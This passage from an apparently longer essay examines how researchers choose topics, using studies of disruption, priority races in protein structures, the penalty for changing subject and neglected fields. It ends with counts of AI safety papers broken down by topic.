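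Disruption scores take about ten years to settle. The score for the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA was about 0.2 in the year of publication, nearly 0.8 ten years later and 0.96 by 2018. The score for David Baltimore's 1970 paper on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA fell to −0.45 within five years and has hardly changed since. Lin and colleagues point out that the later a paper is cited, the older its sources are by then, and the more likely it is to be cited without them. A five-year window, the usual choice for this index, is therefore too short for some disruptive papers. A score can also rise simply because citations to a paper's sources have declined faster than citations to the paper itself.

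In 2025, Li and colleagues, including two of the same three authors, reported the opposite relationship. Across 41 million papers, greater novelty was associated with lower disruption scores in every broad field, period and range of team sizes. They describe novel papers as gaining short bursts of attention and disruptive papers as having a longer influence.

Much of the conflict probably comes from a change in how novelty is defined. Li and colleagues use the 10th percentile of a paper's z-scores instead of the median, so a few distant sources are enough for a high score. As an illustration, assume that a later paper citing the original has a 3% chance of also citing each source from the original's home field and a 0.5% chance of citing each distant source. If the original has 40 home-field sources, 30% of the papers citing it would cite none of its sources. Replacing three of those sources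 with distant ones raises the figure only to 32%, because 37 home-field sources remain. With 10 home-field sources and 30 distant ones, it would reach 63%. Three distant sources are enough to give the paper an unusual 10th percentile, but of these examples only the one with 30 would have an unusual median.

The two definitions also give opposite trends over time. The share of papers with an atypical median fell between 1970 and 2000, while the number and share with a very atypical 10th percentile rose steeply between 1965 and 2020. Authors seem to be adding distant sources to otherwise conventional reference lists.

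This accounts for a weaker relationship between novelty and disruption, but not for a negative one. Li and colleagues think the trade-off is real, because an idea assembled from distant parts is unlikely to do any one predecessor's job well enough to replace it. Their evidence comes from 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the journal article that followed. When the later version was more novel, its disruption score tended to be lower. Comparing versions rules out differences between authors, but later versions often have longer reference lists (in one of their examples, 47 references instead of 11), which lower the disruption score whether or not the added references are novel. They also use a second measure of novelty, based on the subjects of a paper's references instead of the journals they appeared in, but that does not remove this problem.

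The two studies' results on timing are easier to reconcile. Both use the Sleeping Beauty Index, which is high when a paper receives few citations at first and a burst of them much later. Lin and colleagues find slightly higher values for novel papers than for conventional ones (a correlation of 0.08 on a logarithmic scale). Li and colleagues find higher values for the most disruptive 5% of papers than for the most novel 5%. Novel papers could therefore wait longer for recognition than conventional papers but not as long as disruptive ones. Li and colleagues' comparison is also partly circular, because late citations tend to raise the disruption score, so choosing papers with high scores favours those cited late.

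Li and colleagues also examine ten papers that scientists most often nominated as disruptive, and argue that novelty is a poor guide to breakthroughs. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, for example, cites exactly the logicians one would expect. But of the nine papers with a usable novelty score, five have an atypical 10th percentile, compared with between a third and two fifths of all papers in the 1990s. Nine papers are too few to show whether novelty helps. The tenth, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer (the neural network design behind ChatGPT), has no usable score because it mostly cites conference papers and the measure covers only journals. This limitation would affect any field that publishes mainly at conferences.

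Their most relevant result for choosing a topic suggests that highly cited disruptive papers tend to compete directly with an established work on the same topic. They took papers with at least 500 citations and used a language model to compare each paper's title and abstract with those of its most-cited reference. Among papers with positive disruption scores, the most disruptive were about 65 percentile points closer in topic to that reference than the least disruptive, or 29 points after adjusting for field, date and citation counts. Popular topics offer researchers an obvious work to displace, which isolated topics may lack. But the comparison included only papers that had already succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others tried to displace the same works and failed.

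## How researchers choose topics, and what racing does in popular ones

A topic can become overcrowded even if everyone working on it has chosen sensibly, because what a researcher gets from a topic differs from what they add to it. Scientists are rewarded largely with credit, which under the priority rule goes to whoever makes a discovery first rather than to others working towards it. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) stresses that this holds no matter how close the others were. Strevens and some other philosophers defend the rule as a way of spreading people across different lines of research. Economists who model similar races tend to conclude that too many people join the most attractive ones.

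### Two topics and thirty researchers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess at structures and build models of them. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist uses it, and they never find the answer because only model-building would have worked. Some of the chemists should have built models, even though each one's choice of crystallography was reasonable. Kitcher's real example is continental drift, which in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to require impossibly large forces. He argues that geology was better off because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory.

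In a second version of the story, the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so people have a reason to leave a crowded method. In the simpler of Kitcher's two models, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p(n) = c(1 − e^(−kn))

where c is the highest chance it could ever reach and k is how quickly extra people bring it there. The model has two methods for one problem, but the same formula can describe two topics with one open question each. Suppose 30 researchers choose between a popular topic with c = 60% and a small one with c = 20%. The two questions are equally valuable, and k is 0.2 for both.

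| How people choose | Popular topic | Small topic | Expected number of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the more promising topic | 30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Everyone maximises their own chance of credit | 25 | 5 | 0.72 |
| Best for the community | 18 | 12 | 0.77 |

With 25 people on one topic and five on the other, each person has about a 2.4% or 2.5% chance of credit, and nobody can improve their chance by moving. A newcomer would have about a 2.3% chance on either topic. But they would raise the chance of an answer by 1.3 percentage points on the five-person topic and by 0.07 points on the popular one, about 18 times less. On the popular topic, nearly all of the newcomer's expected credit would otherwise have gone to other people.

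Researchers who seek credit spread out across topics until their shares of the credit are equal, which can leave a small topic short of people even by society's own standards. The earlier argument assumed that people spread out until one more person would add equal value anywhere. Only under that assumption did it follow that someone who shares society's values gains nothing by choosing a small topic.

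The shortage is smaller when the topics are closer in promise. If the ceilings were 45% and 35%, credit-seekers would put 17 people on the better topic, when the best number would be 16. Kitcher emphasises this kind of case, in which credit-seekers divide themselves almost as well as possible, and much better than the chemists who all chose the same method. So in this model, crowding is worst on topics that are much more promising than the alternatives.

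Kitcher's other model has an S-shaped curve, so a topic makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people. Suppose there are 100 researchers and two topics. The popular topic has at most a 60% chance of success and the other at most 30%, and each reaches its maximum with 20 people. If everyone is on the popular topic, each has a 0.6% chance of credit. Someone who left alone would have a 0.2% chance, so nobody leaves, even though the popular topic would do just as well without them. Five people who left together would have a 0.9% chance each. Kitcher concludes that laboratory heads who can move a whole group at once make a community more flexible. On this curve the tenth person on a topic adds about ten times as much as the first, so the argument from diminishing returns can lead to the wrong conclusion for a very small topic.

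Strevens treats the priority rule, like any scheme of scientific rewards, as a way to allocate people and money among research programmes for society's benefit. Rewarding only the first discoverer makes sense if a second discovery of the same thing adds little. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon challenge this defence. Weisberg reports on his project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that they found that slightly weakening two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models leads to qualitatively different behaviour. Kitcher himself acknowledges that the researchers in his model know how likely each method is to succeed, while real researchers can only guess.

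Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, use a different model, in which scientists explore a landscape they don't know in advance. They find that "mavericks" make the "followers" around them more productive, and that a mixture of the two is ideal in many areas of research. If so, a person who explores a neglected area may contribute partly by giving other people work to follow, which a count of that person's own discoveries wouldn't include.

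### Why good problems attract too many people

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, model firms choosing among many research problems. They find that competition puts too many resources into the problems with the highest returns, even when these are also the most valuable to society. In the extreme case, the research as a whole is worth only as much as if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

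A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one problem is worth 50 units and a single person could solve it, while each of 100 researchers could instead solve an ordinary problem worth 1 unit. If everyone who works on the valuable problem has an equal chance of getting the 50 units, people will join until there are 50 of them, because each can then expect 1 unit, the same as elsewhere. Together the 100 researchers produce 50 units from the valuable problem and 50 from ordinary ones. They would have produced the same total by ignoring the valuable problem altogether. With one person on it and 99 on ordinary problems, the total would be 149. (The example leaves out the benefit of getting the answer sooner, which would justify more than one person.)

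A 2017 draft of the paper traces the overcrowding to three distortions. First, someone who joins a race reduces the expected winnings of those already in it. Second, people who keep switching problems duplicate each other's preparation. A seminar abstract from the same year describes the third as a failure to consider the future value of an unsolved problem. A good problem left unsolved this year is still there next year, when someone may be free to work on it with less effort. Competitors ignore this because a rival will probably have solved it by then. As a result, they tackle good problems too soon and leave a poorer set of open problems for later.

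Competition may favour easy projects as well as valuable ones. According to an abstract quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus find that two things distort the direction of research: firms race towards easy projects, and they fail to capture the full value of their inventions. If researchers behave the same way, some neglected topics will be neglected because they are hard, and these may never have had easy problems to solve. However, these results are about firms that compete for profit. Scientists compete for credit, which they often share, so the results don't show how large the distortion is in science.

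### What people actually choose

In the 2015 study discussed earlier, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans also found that the extra citations earned by work on new chemical combinations did not make up for the greater risk of ending up with nothing to publish. Abstracts don't record failed projects, so this comparison depends on assumptions about how often such projects fail. Still, researchers who choose familiar topics may be judging their own interests correctly, so the conservatism of most published work need not come from timidity or lack of imagination.

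In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues tested whether those choices also suit science as a whole. They used millions of papers and patents to infer how researchers typically choose which chemical relationships to study, then compared that strategy with thousands of simulated alternatives. The typical strategy builds up knowledge around molecules already known to be important. It worked well when the area was new but poorly once it was mature. Taking more risks and publishing failed experiments would have sped up discovery. The simulations measure how quickly a strategy uncovers relationships, and some of those that biologists neglected may have been less useful.

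Human genes are a good test of whether neglect reflects low value, because there is a fixed list of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger and colleagues used a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties, and what was known about related genes in other species, to predict much of the variation in how many papers each gene had. Many of these properties affect how easy a gene is to study with established techniques. The study also identifies genes that appear important but have received little attention. At least some neglect therefore seems to outlast the technical difficulty that caused it, though a gene that looks important in a database may still prove unimportant in the laboratory.

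New tools can also narrow the range of topics. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who use AI tools publish more papers and receive more citations than those who don't, but that research using AI covers a somewhat narrower range of topics. This is probably because the tools work best where data are already plentiful, usually in established topics. Some of the individual advantage may come from differences between the scientists who choose to adopt the tools and those who don't. The pattern still has the same form as Kitcher's problem, since each user can benefit while the field as a whole explores less.

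### How protein records reveal a race

Most races leave little record, because the losers often abandon their projects. Structural biology is an exception. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and most journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps each structure secret until its release, usually two to six months after upload and around the time of publication. It also groups proteins by similarity.

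Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find teams that had each finished the same or a very similar protein before either could see the other's result. The team with the earlier release date won, and the other was scooped. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data on a protein complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure a week before the Leiden team, in March 2013, and the archive released it in June, two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper, published in *Science*, had 52 citations after five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. The Leiden team noted that the two structures were essentially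 identical.

On average, scooped papers received 21% fewer citations over five years than winning ones and were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The losing paper still received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, although economists often assume that the winner takes everything. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared. When both papers reached ranked journals, the gap was 16%. It shrank to 4% after adjusting for the journal, which suggests that editors care much more than readers about who was first.

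Scientists who were scooped also received 20% fewer citations to their other papers over the next five years, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. A well-known lab that beat an unknown one received 65% of the combined citations, whereas an unknown lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

The evidence that losing caused these differences is fairly strong, although winners weren't chosen at random. Winning teams came from top-50 universities slightly more often (28% against 22%), and Hill and Stein predicted that they would normally get about 6% more citations than the losing teams. These gaps are small compared with the penalty, and adjusting for a long list of team characteristics reduced the estimated penalty only from about 24% to 21%. The two teams' structures were also of nearly equal quality. The estimate may not apply to fields where questions have more than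 one right answer, such as economics, where two papers on the same question can be quite different.

It also covers only teams that had already finished. The penalty was much larger for teams scooped shortly after uploading than for those scooped just before publication, probably because top journals rarely accept a paper known to have been scooped.

Researchers greatly overestimate the risk of being scooped between submission and publication. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance at 27% and the citation penalty at 59%. In the records, the figures were 3% and 21%. Multiplied together, the biologists' estimates imply an expected loss of about 16% of citations, compared with 0.6% in the data. Only 9% of those invited replied, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. If these fears lead people to avoid popular topics, they partly offset the overcrowding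 that the economic models predict. They could also make the people who stay work too fast.

### Speed and quality

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether competition makes researchers rush. The most important projects should attract the most rivals, and researchers who expect rivals have more to lose by taking extra time, so the most important results would be the least carefully done.

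To test this, they needed a measure of each protein's importance that did not depend on how the project turned out. They predicted how highly cited each protein's first structure would be from what researchers could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the species it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it, and called this prediction the project's potential. It explains only about 18% of the variation in citations, but it uses the sort of information that would draw people to a project. Quality is easier to measure than in most fields because the archive records how precise the experimental data are and how well the proposed structure fits them.

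Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Researchers completed them two and a half months faster, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Researchers who care less about quality may also prefer famous proteins, but a quality gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained when comparing projects by the same senior scientist. The difference in speed was no longer statistically clear in that comparison.

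Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are harder to work with. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only a tenth. They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which governments and other funders pay to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories, so they have less reason to race. On unimportant proteins, the two groups' structures were of similar quality. As potential rose, quality fell much faster in the ordinary laboratories, and the difference between the two trends implies that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations.

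Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as a conservative estimate, because the structural-genomics groups may compete a little themselves. But the estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty of important proteins affects both kinds of researcher equally. This could be wrong, because the structural-genomics groups mostly choose smaller and simpler structures, and the resulting bias could go in either direction. A separate experiment makes the causal explanation more believable. Hill and Stein surveyed researchers in several fields and randomly varied how much competition a hypothetical project faced. Those told to expect more competition said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, but the researchers did not choose how much competition they faced.

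Most of the lost quality eventually returns because other teams solve the important structures again, so the lasting cost is the repeated work. Assuming a cost of about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had made worse. The range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion when the estimate also allows for uncertainty in the cost of each repeat.

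### Results that would have come soon anyway

A race is direct evidence about counterfactual impact. If two teams both finish the same structure, removing one would usually delay the result by only a few months, even though the two papers in an average race together receive about 52 citations in five years.

In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery, including Darwin and Wallace's independent work on natural selection. These show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. In surveys that Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two thirds of scientists reported having been scooped at least once. This suggests that multiple discovery is common, but it is little evidence of how often a typical project is scooped, because someone who has published fifty papers could easily have been scooped once. Michaël Bikard later looked for papers with similar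 content that appeared around the same time and were often cited together by other papers. As Hill and Stein point out, this method misses races in which the loser gave up or nobody cited the second paper.

The protein archive includes many of those losers, yet only about 5% of its projects were in a late-stage race. The share was just over 10% for the most important new structures and a little under 6% for the least important. These percentages are lower bounds on the share of results that someone else would soon have produced anyway, because they exclude rivals who had not finished and people who would have started if the topic had stayed open.

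Late races alone therefore cannot make work on a popular topic much less valuable. Suppose that, without the project, a raced structure would have arrived three months later and any other structure three years later. A project with a 10% chance of a late race then brings its result forward by 2.7 years on average, and one with a 6% chance by 2.8 years. Work on popular topics would be much less valuable only if their unraced results would also have arrived much sooner without the project. That is plausible, since more people are looking for things to work on in those topics, but Hill and Stein did not design their studies to measure it.

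### What a second team adds

These calculations count the second team's work as redundant, which it often isn't. For example, the Leiden group confirmed Irvine's structure with a different combination of techniques. Teams that learned of a rival's result before uploading their own took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after uploading. They tended to use the extra time to add more structures, analyse what the protein does and build on the winner's findings. Most of the quality lost to racing was recovered only because later teams went back to already-published structures.

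*Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) argues that the defence of the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If the first result is certainly right, a second team reaching the same result adds at most some detail. But if the first result has an even chance of being wrong, the second team may contribute as much as the first, though the rule gives it little or no credit. How much effort crowding wastes therefore depends on how reliable first results are, and protein structures are unusually easy to check.

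A researcher who works alone on a neglected topic can take as long as the work needs, without fear of being scooped. But if they make a mistake, there may be nobody else with the knowledge or motive to find it. In a field without objective quality scores, rival teams may be a popular topic's main protection against error. A second or third researcher on a neglected topic may therefore contribute more than their own new results, because they can also find mistakes in existing work.

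## The cost of moving into a little-studied area

Most people who could join a neglected topic already work on another one, where they know which methods fail, have colleagues to ask and use tools built for its problems. Reviewers there can judge their papers, and readers recognise their names. A researcher who moves to another popular topic gives up much of this but can replace it with courses, standard tools and experienced collaborators. On a topic with five people, some of these replacements don't exist yet. The 30-fold advantage of a topic with 10 people over one with 300 depends on a newcomer being equally productive on either, which is doubtful for anyone who has to change subject.

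### How impact falls with distance

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measures how much less impact papers have when researchers change subject. It compares the journals a new paper cites with those its author cited in earlier papers. The size of the pivot is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the lists have no journal in common.

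Suppose a physicist who has only ever cited one physics journal writes a paper about living cells. If the paper cites that journal 30 times and a biology journal 10 times, the pivot is 1 − 30/√(30² + 10²), or 0.05. If it cites the physics journal 5 times and the biology journal 35 times, the pivot is 0.86. The first pivot is smaller, even though the topic is the same, because the physicist relies mostly on familiar sources.

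Hill, Yin and colleagues applied the measure to millions of papers and patents. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% ranked in the top 5% by citations, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appears in nearly every field, at every career stage, and for teams as well as individuals. It has also grown over the past five decades.

Researchers usually choose when to change subject, and those whose work is going badly may be more likely to do so. Hill, Yin and colleagues therefore looked at two kinds of outside shock. A retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper as unreliable, pushes other researchers who had been building on that paper towards new subjects. The COVID-19 pandemic pulled people from many fields into research on one disease. The penalty for changing subject was substantial in both cases. The retraction test is imperfect, because a retraction may also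 damage the reputation of work that relied on the withdrawn paper, which would lower those researchers' citations even if they never moved.

### The topic, the newcomer or the audience

The penalty comes from how far researchers move, and probably not from the unpopularity of the topic they move to. COVID-19 was the most popular topic in science, yet researchers who came to it from more distant work still did worse. People who join a crowded topic far from their own should therefore expect a penalty too. They may face very little penalty for moving to a neglected topic close to their current work.

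It is hard to tell whether newcomers do weaker work or get a worse reception. Papers with large pivots draw less on established combinations of sources and are less often published, but either explanation would account for both. Patents provide some evidence. Shi and Evans (2023) point out in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* that patent examiners do not enforce disciplinary boundaries as scientific reviewers do. Yet inventors also face a pivot penalty, and patents further from their earlier work have less market impact, so unsympathetic reviewers can't be the whole explanation.

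Doctoral applicants have not yet built up the expertise and contacts that an established scientist gives up by moving, but *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that those who change discipline still face a penalty in admissions. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of that penalty. This could mean that evaluators need reassurance from someone they trust, though students with such a letter may also be better prepared.

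Students admitted from another discipline are less likely to graduate than their classmates and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact. Their lower graduation rate suggests that at least some of their handicap is real, because if evaluators were merely prejudiced, the students they admitted should be stronger than their classmates and graduate more often. The lower rate could also come from poor supervision, which would be a drawback of crossing disciplines but not a weakness in the student.

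### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Outsiders nevertheless write some of the most highly cited papers in a subfield. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61.

Azoulay and colleagues defined these subfields by taking each paper that the scientist's laboratory had published in the last five years of the scientist's life and using PubMed's search for related articles. The search compares keywords, titles and abstracts, and ignores citations and collaborations. For a 1998 paper on yeast from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, it found 72 related articles. The method produced 3,076 subfields, which they compared with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.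 The typical subfield had only about 58 papers when the scientist died. Subfields this small are roughly the size of the topics a person chooses between, and far smaller than the fields in Chu and Evans's study.

After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The table shows that this increase was steepest among the most highly cited papers. The table's percentages are converted from the published regression coefficients, and its citation ranks are relative to all PubMed papers from the same year.

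| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Second quarter | +1% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Third quarter | +3% (not clearly different from zero) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

If papers in these subfields had the same spread of citations as PubMed as a whole, about a third of the net increase would be in the top 5%. That figure is rough, but it is far higher than the 2.2% hit rate of papers with the largest pivots.

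The extra papers came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield, though most were not new to research. They worked on the subfield's main questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere. Papers citing no work from the subfield increased by about 14%, while papers citing some did not increase. Measured by the disruption index, the new papers did not radically displace earlier work.

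The deaths are good evidence of causation because their timing had little to do with the state of the subfield. The results also hold for sudden deaths, when the scientist could not have arranged a succession. It is less clear what had kept outsiders away. Only three of the 452 scientists had recently sat on a funding panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and three had edited a journal, so few could have blocked rivals directly. But papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% where the dead scientist had an above-average citation count and by 4% in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist deters outsiders. Entry also tended to be weaker in close-knit subfields and where former collaborators held influential positions, though not all of these differences were statistically clear.

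A topic can have few researchers because one person dominates it, and a newcomer may find such a topic harder to enter than a larger one with no obvious leader.

The outsiders did not publish more in total. Their papers in these subfields replaced work they would have done elsewhere, so part of the apparent gain is a loss to other topics. The study also does not show how many outsiders tried to enter and failed. The subfields already had open questions, methods and readers, which a person starting a topic from nothing would not have.

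### Taking familiar tools to a distant audience

Shi and Evans also find an advantage for outsiders. They trained a model to predict which keywords, and which cited journals, would appear together in the following year's papers. A paper is surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. In biomedicine, nearly half of the papers with the most surprising keywords and journals became hits, meaning they ranked in the top 10% by citations among papers published that year.

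Shi and Evans then measured how unusual each author's range of past research areas was, how unusual the mix of areas across the team was, and how far the journal was from the team members' own backgrounds. They call publishing in a distant journal a knowledge expedition. Hits became more common as each measure rose, and the increase was fastest for expeditions. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely to produce a hit as a random paper. The pattern was even stronger in physics, but expeditions had no significant association with hits among patents.

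The two studies measure distance differently, which may be why this result seems to contradict the pivot penalty. A pivot is a change in the sources an author uses, while an expedition is a gap between the author's background and the journal that publishes the paper. The physicist who wrote about cells using mostly physics sources had a pivot of only 0.05, but the paper would be a long expedition if a biology journal published it. In the same journal, the version with 35 biology references would be both a long expedition and a large pivot. People may therefore do well when they take familiar tools to a new audience and badly when they have to learn new ones. The outsiders in the subfields of dead scientists fit this explanation, since their extra papers addressed the subfields' own questions with ideas from elsewhere. However, neither the pivot study nor the expedition study was designed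 to test this explanation.

Selection could also explain some of the difference. Shi and Evans include only papers that passed peer review, and a biology journal may accept a physicist's paper only if it is unusually good. The most surprising expeditions have a 35% chance of being a hit, compared with 10% for a random paper. Per attempt, that advantage would disappear if these expeditions were less than 29% as likely as ordinary projects to end in a published paper. Nobody has counted the failed attempts, and Shi and Evans leave open whether expeditions cause the higher impact.

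### When a topic is too neglected

None of these studies covers a topic that nobody works on. Saulius Šimčikas (2020) discusses such topics in *A cause can be too neglected*, using examples from animal welfare such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. At first he saw it as an advantage that apparently nobody was working on these problems. He later saw it as a disadvantage too, because the first people to work on a problem have to build up the knowledge from scratch and probably need a new organisation in which every employee is a beginner.

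Set-up costs bend the start of the returns curve into an S shape, as in Kitcher's model of a topic that needs a critical mass. An invented formula shows what this can do to the marginal value of one more person. Let the total value of n researchers' work on a topic be

V(n) = 100 ln(1 + n²/25)

When n is small, each person makes the next one more productive, because they can share tools and check each other's work. As n grows, returns become approximately logarithmic, as described earlier.

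| Researcher | Value added |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3.9 |
| 2nd | 10.9 |
| 5th | 19.8 |
| 10th | 16.5 |
| 30th | 6.6 |
| 100th | 2.0 |

On this curve, the fifth researcher adds five times as much as the first and ten times as much as the hundredth. The first adds as much as the fifty-first, so starting an empty topic is better than joining one with more than about fifty people, but worse than joining one with between one and forty-nine. Someone who ranked topics purely by how few people worked on them would therefore place an empty topic above the much better ones with four or five people.

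The numbers depend on the 25 in the formula, which sets how many people a topic needs before research on it goes well. A mathematician who needs only paper may need almost no set-up, while a laboratory science could need far more than five people. No study seems to have estimated this curve for real topics.

### When the cost is worth paying

A newcomer's personal losses can be compared with the advantage of a less crowded topic. Papers with the smallest pivots are 3.4 times as likely to be hits as those with the largest. Suppose, as a pessimistic case, that moving to a distant small topic makes a researcher 3.4 times less productive. With logarithmic returns, they would still add about nine times as much on a topic with 10 people as on their current one with 300. With the square-root returns that one study found in new fields, they would add only about 1.6 times as much. If their current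 topic had 30 people instead, the logarithmic advantage would be threefold, and the penalty would cancel it. (Hit rates are a poor measure of the good a paper does, so this only shows how large the advantage must be to survive a penalty of that size.)

Moving into a little-studied area makes more sense for people who stay there longer. If a newcomer works at a third of their normal productivity for two years and then recovers fully, they lose 44% of their output over a three-year stay but only 13% over ten years. Someone on a short fellowship therefore has much more reason to choose a topic near their existing skills.

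Set-up work is different because other people can benefit from what the first researcher builds. In the S-shaped example, the first researcher adds only 3.9 if nobody follows. Suppose this work leads four others to join from a topic with 100 people. Together the five produce 69.3, and the old topic loses about 8.1. Someone who could instead add 19.8 as the fifth researcher on an existing small topic should start the new one only if the chance that the four will follow is above about 28%. If the four would soon have started the topic anyway, the first researcher deserves credit only for the time saved.

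Whether others follow depends partly on what the first person leaves behind. A public dataset, a working method or a clear list of open problems makes it easier for everyone who comes later to get started. If the first person leaves after two years without passing on their skills, the next one has to repeat most of the set-up work.

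## How large and how concentrated alignment research is

The argument from diminishing returns is useful only if we know roughly how many people work on each topic. For AI alignment, only partial counts exist, and they differ more than tenfold because they measure different things.

### Growth at the main AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences instead of in journals. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics.

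| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold while the conferences grew 2.9-fold, so safety's share of accepted papers rose about 13-fold. Other counts also show growth. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses data through 2023, reports an especially big jump that year but still describes safety as a tiny part of AI research. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that safety and robustness had the steepest growth of any AI topic it tracked between 2020 and 2025.

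For Silva's count, a language model first classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, assigning unclear cases to safety or ethics. A second model then rated how central safety was to each of the 3,172 safety papers and removed those that treated it as a side note, which left 2,182. This second step is the least reliable. When a model from another company repeated it on a sample, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but most papers pass this step, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. A human reader checked the 34 disagreements and agreed with the original model on 29.

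Some of the growth may come from the definition of safety research. Silva counts an attack on an image classifier as reliability research but a similar attack on a language model as safety research. As AI researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, some of their work would have begun to count as safety research even though its purpose hadn't changed.

### The largest and smallest topics

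Silva also assigned each safety paper one main topic. The table lists some of the nineteen topics and the number of papers on each over all six years.

| Topic | What it studies | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model's internal workings produce its output | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its failures | 422 |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as intended | 398 |
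| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check | 113 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of goal-directed agents | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their aims from their developers | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help cause a catastrophe | 11 |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 3 |
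| Control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 2 |

The three largest topics make up 72% of safety papers. Small classification errors could substantially change the counts for the smallest topics. Two models agreed on a paper's broad topic group about 85% of the time, and moving 1% of the interpretability papers to scheming would raise the scheming count by more than half.

A falling share can also make a topic seem to be shrinking when it isn't. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of 34 safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% of 1,282 in 2025, which Silva describes as almost disappearing. Those shares work out to six papers in 2020 and seven or eight in 2025, so the topic stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew. The combined share of interpretability and monitoring, a small related topic, also fell, from 55.9% to 32.5%, although their number of papers rose from 19 to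 about 417.

Many of these papers are not about alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent harm from AI systems and treats alignment as its technical core. Red-teaming, for instance, often tests whether a criminal could misuse a model that does what its user asks. Alignment makes up 26% of Silva's safety papers if it includes only alignment training, scalable oversight, agent foundations, scheming, model organisms and control. Adding interpretability raises the figure to 61%, though people also study the insides of models for reasons other than alignment.

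Other definitions of safety are broader still. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and kept 383 papers on AI safety. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a problem statisticians had worked on long before there were concerns about misaligned AI.

### What yearly reviews and headcounts add

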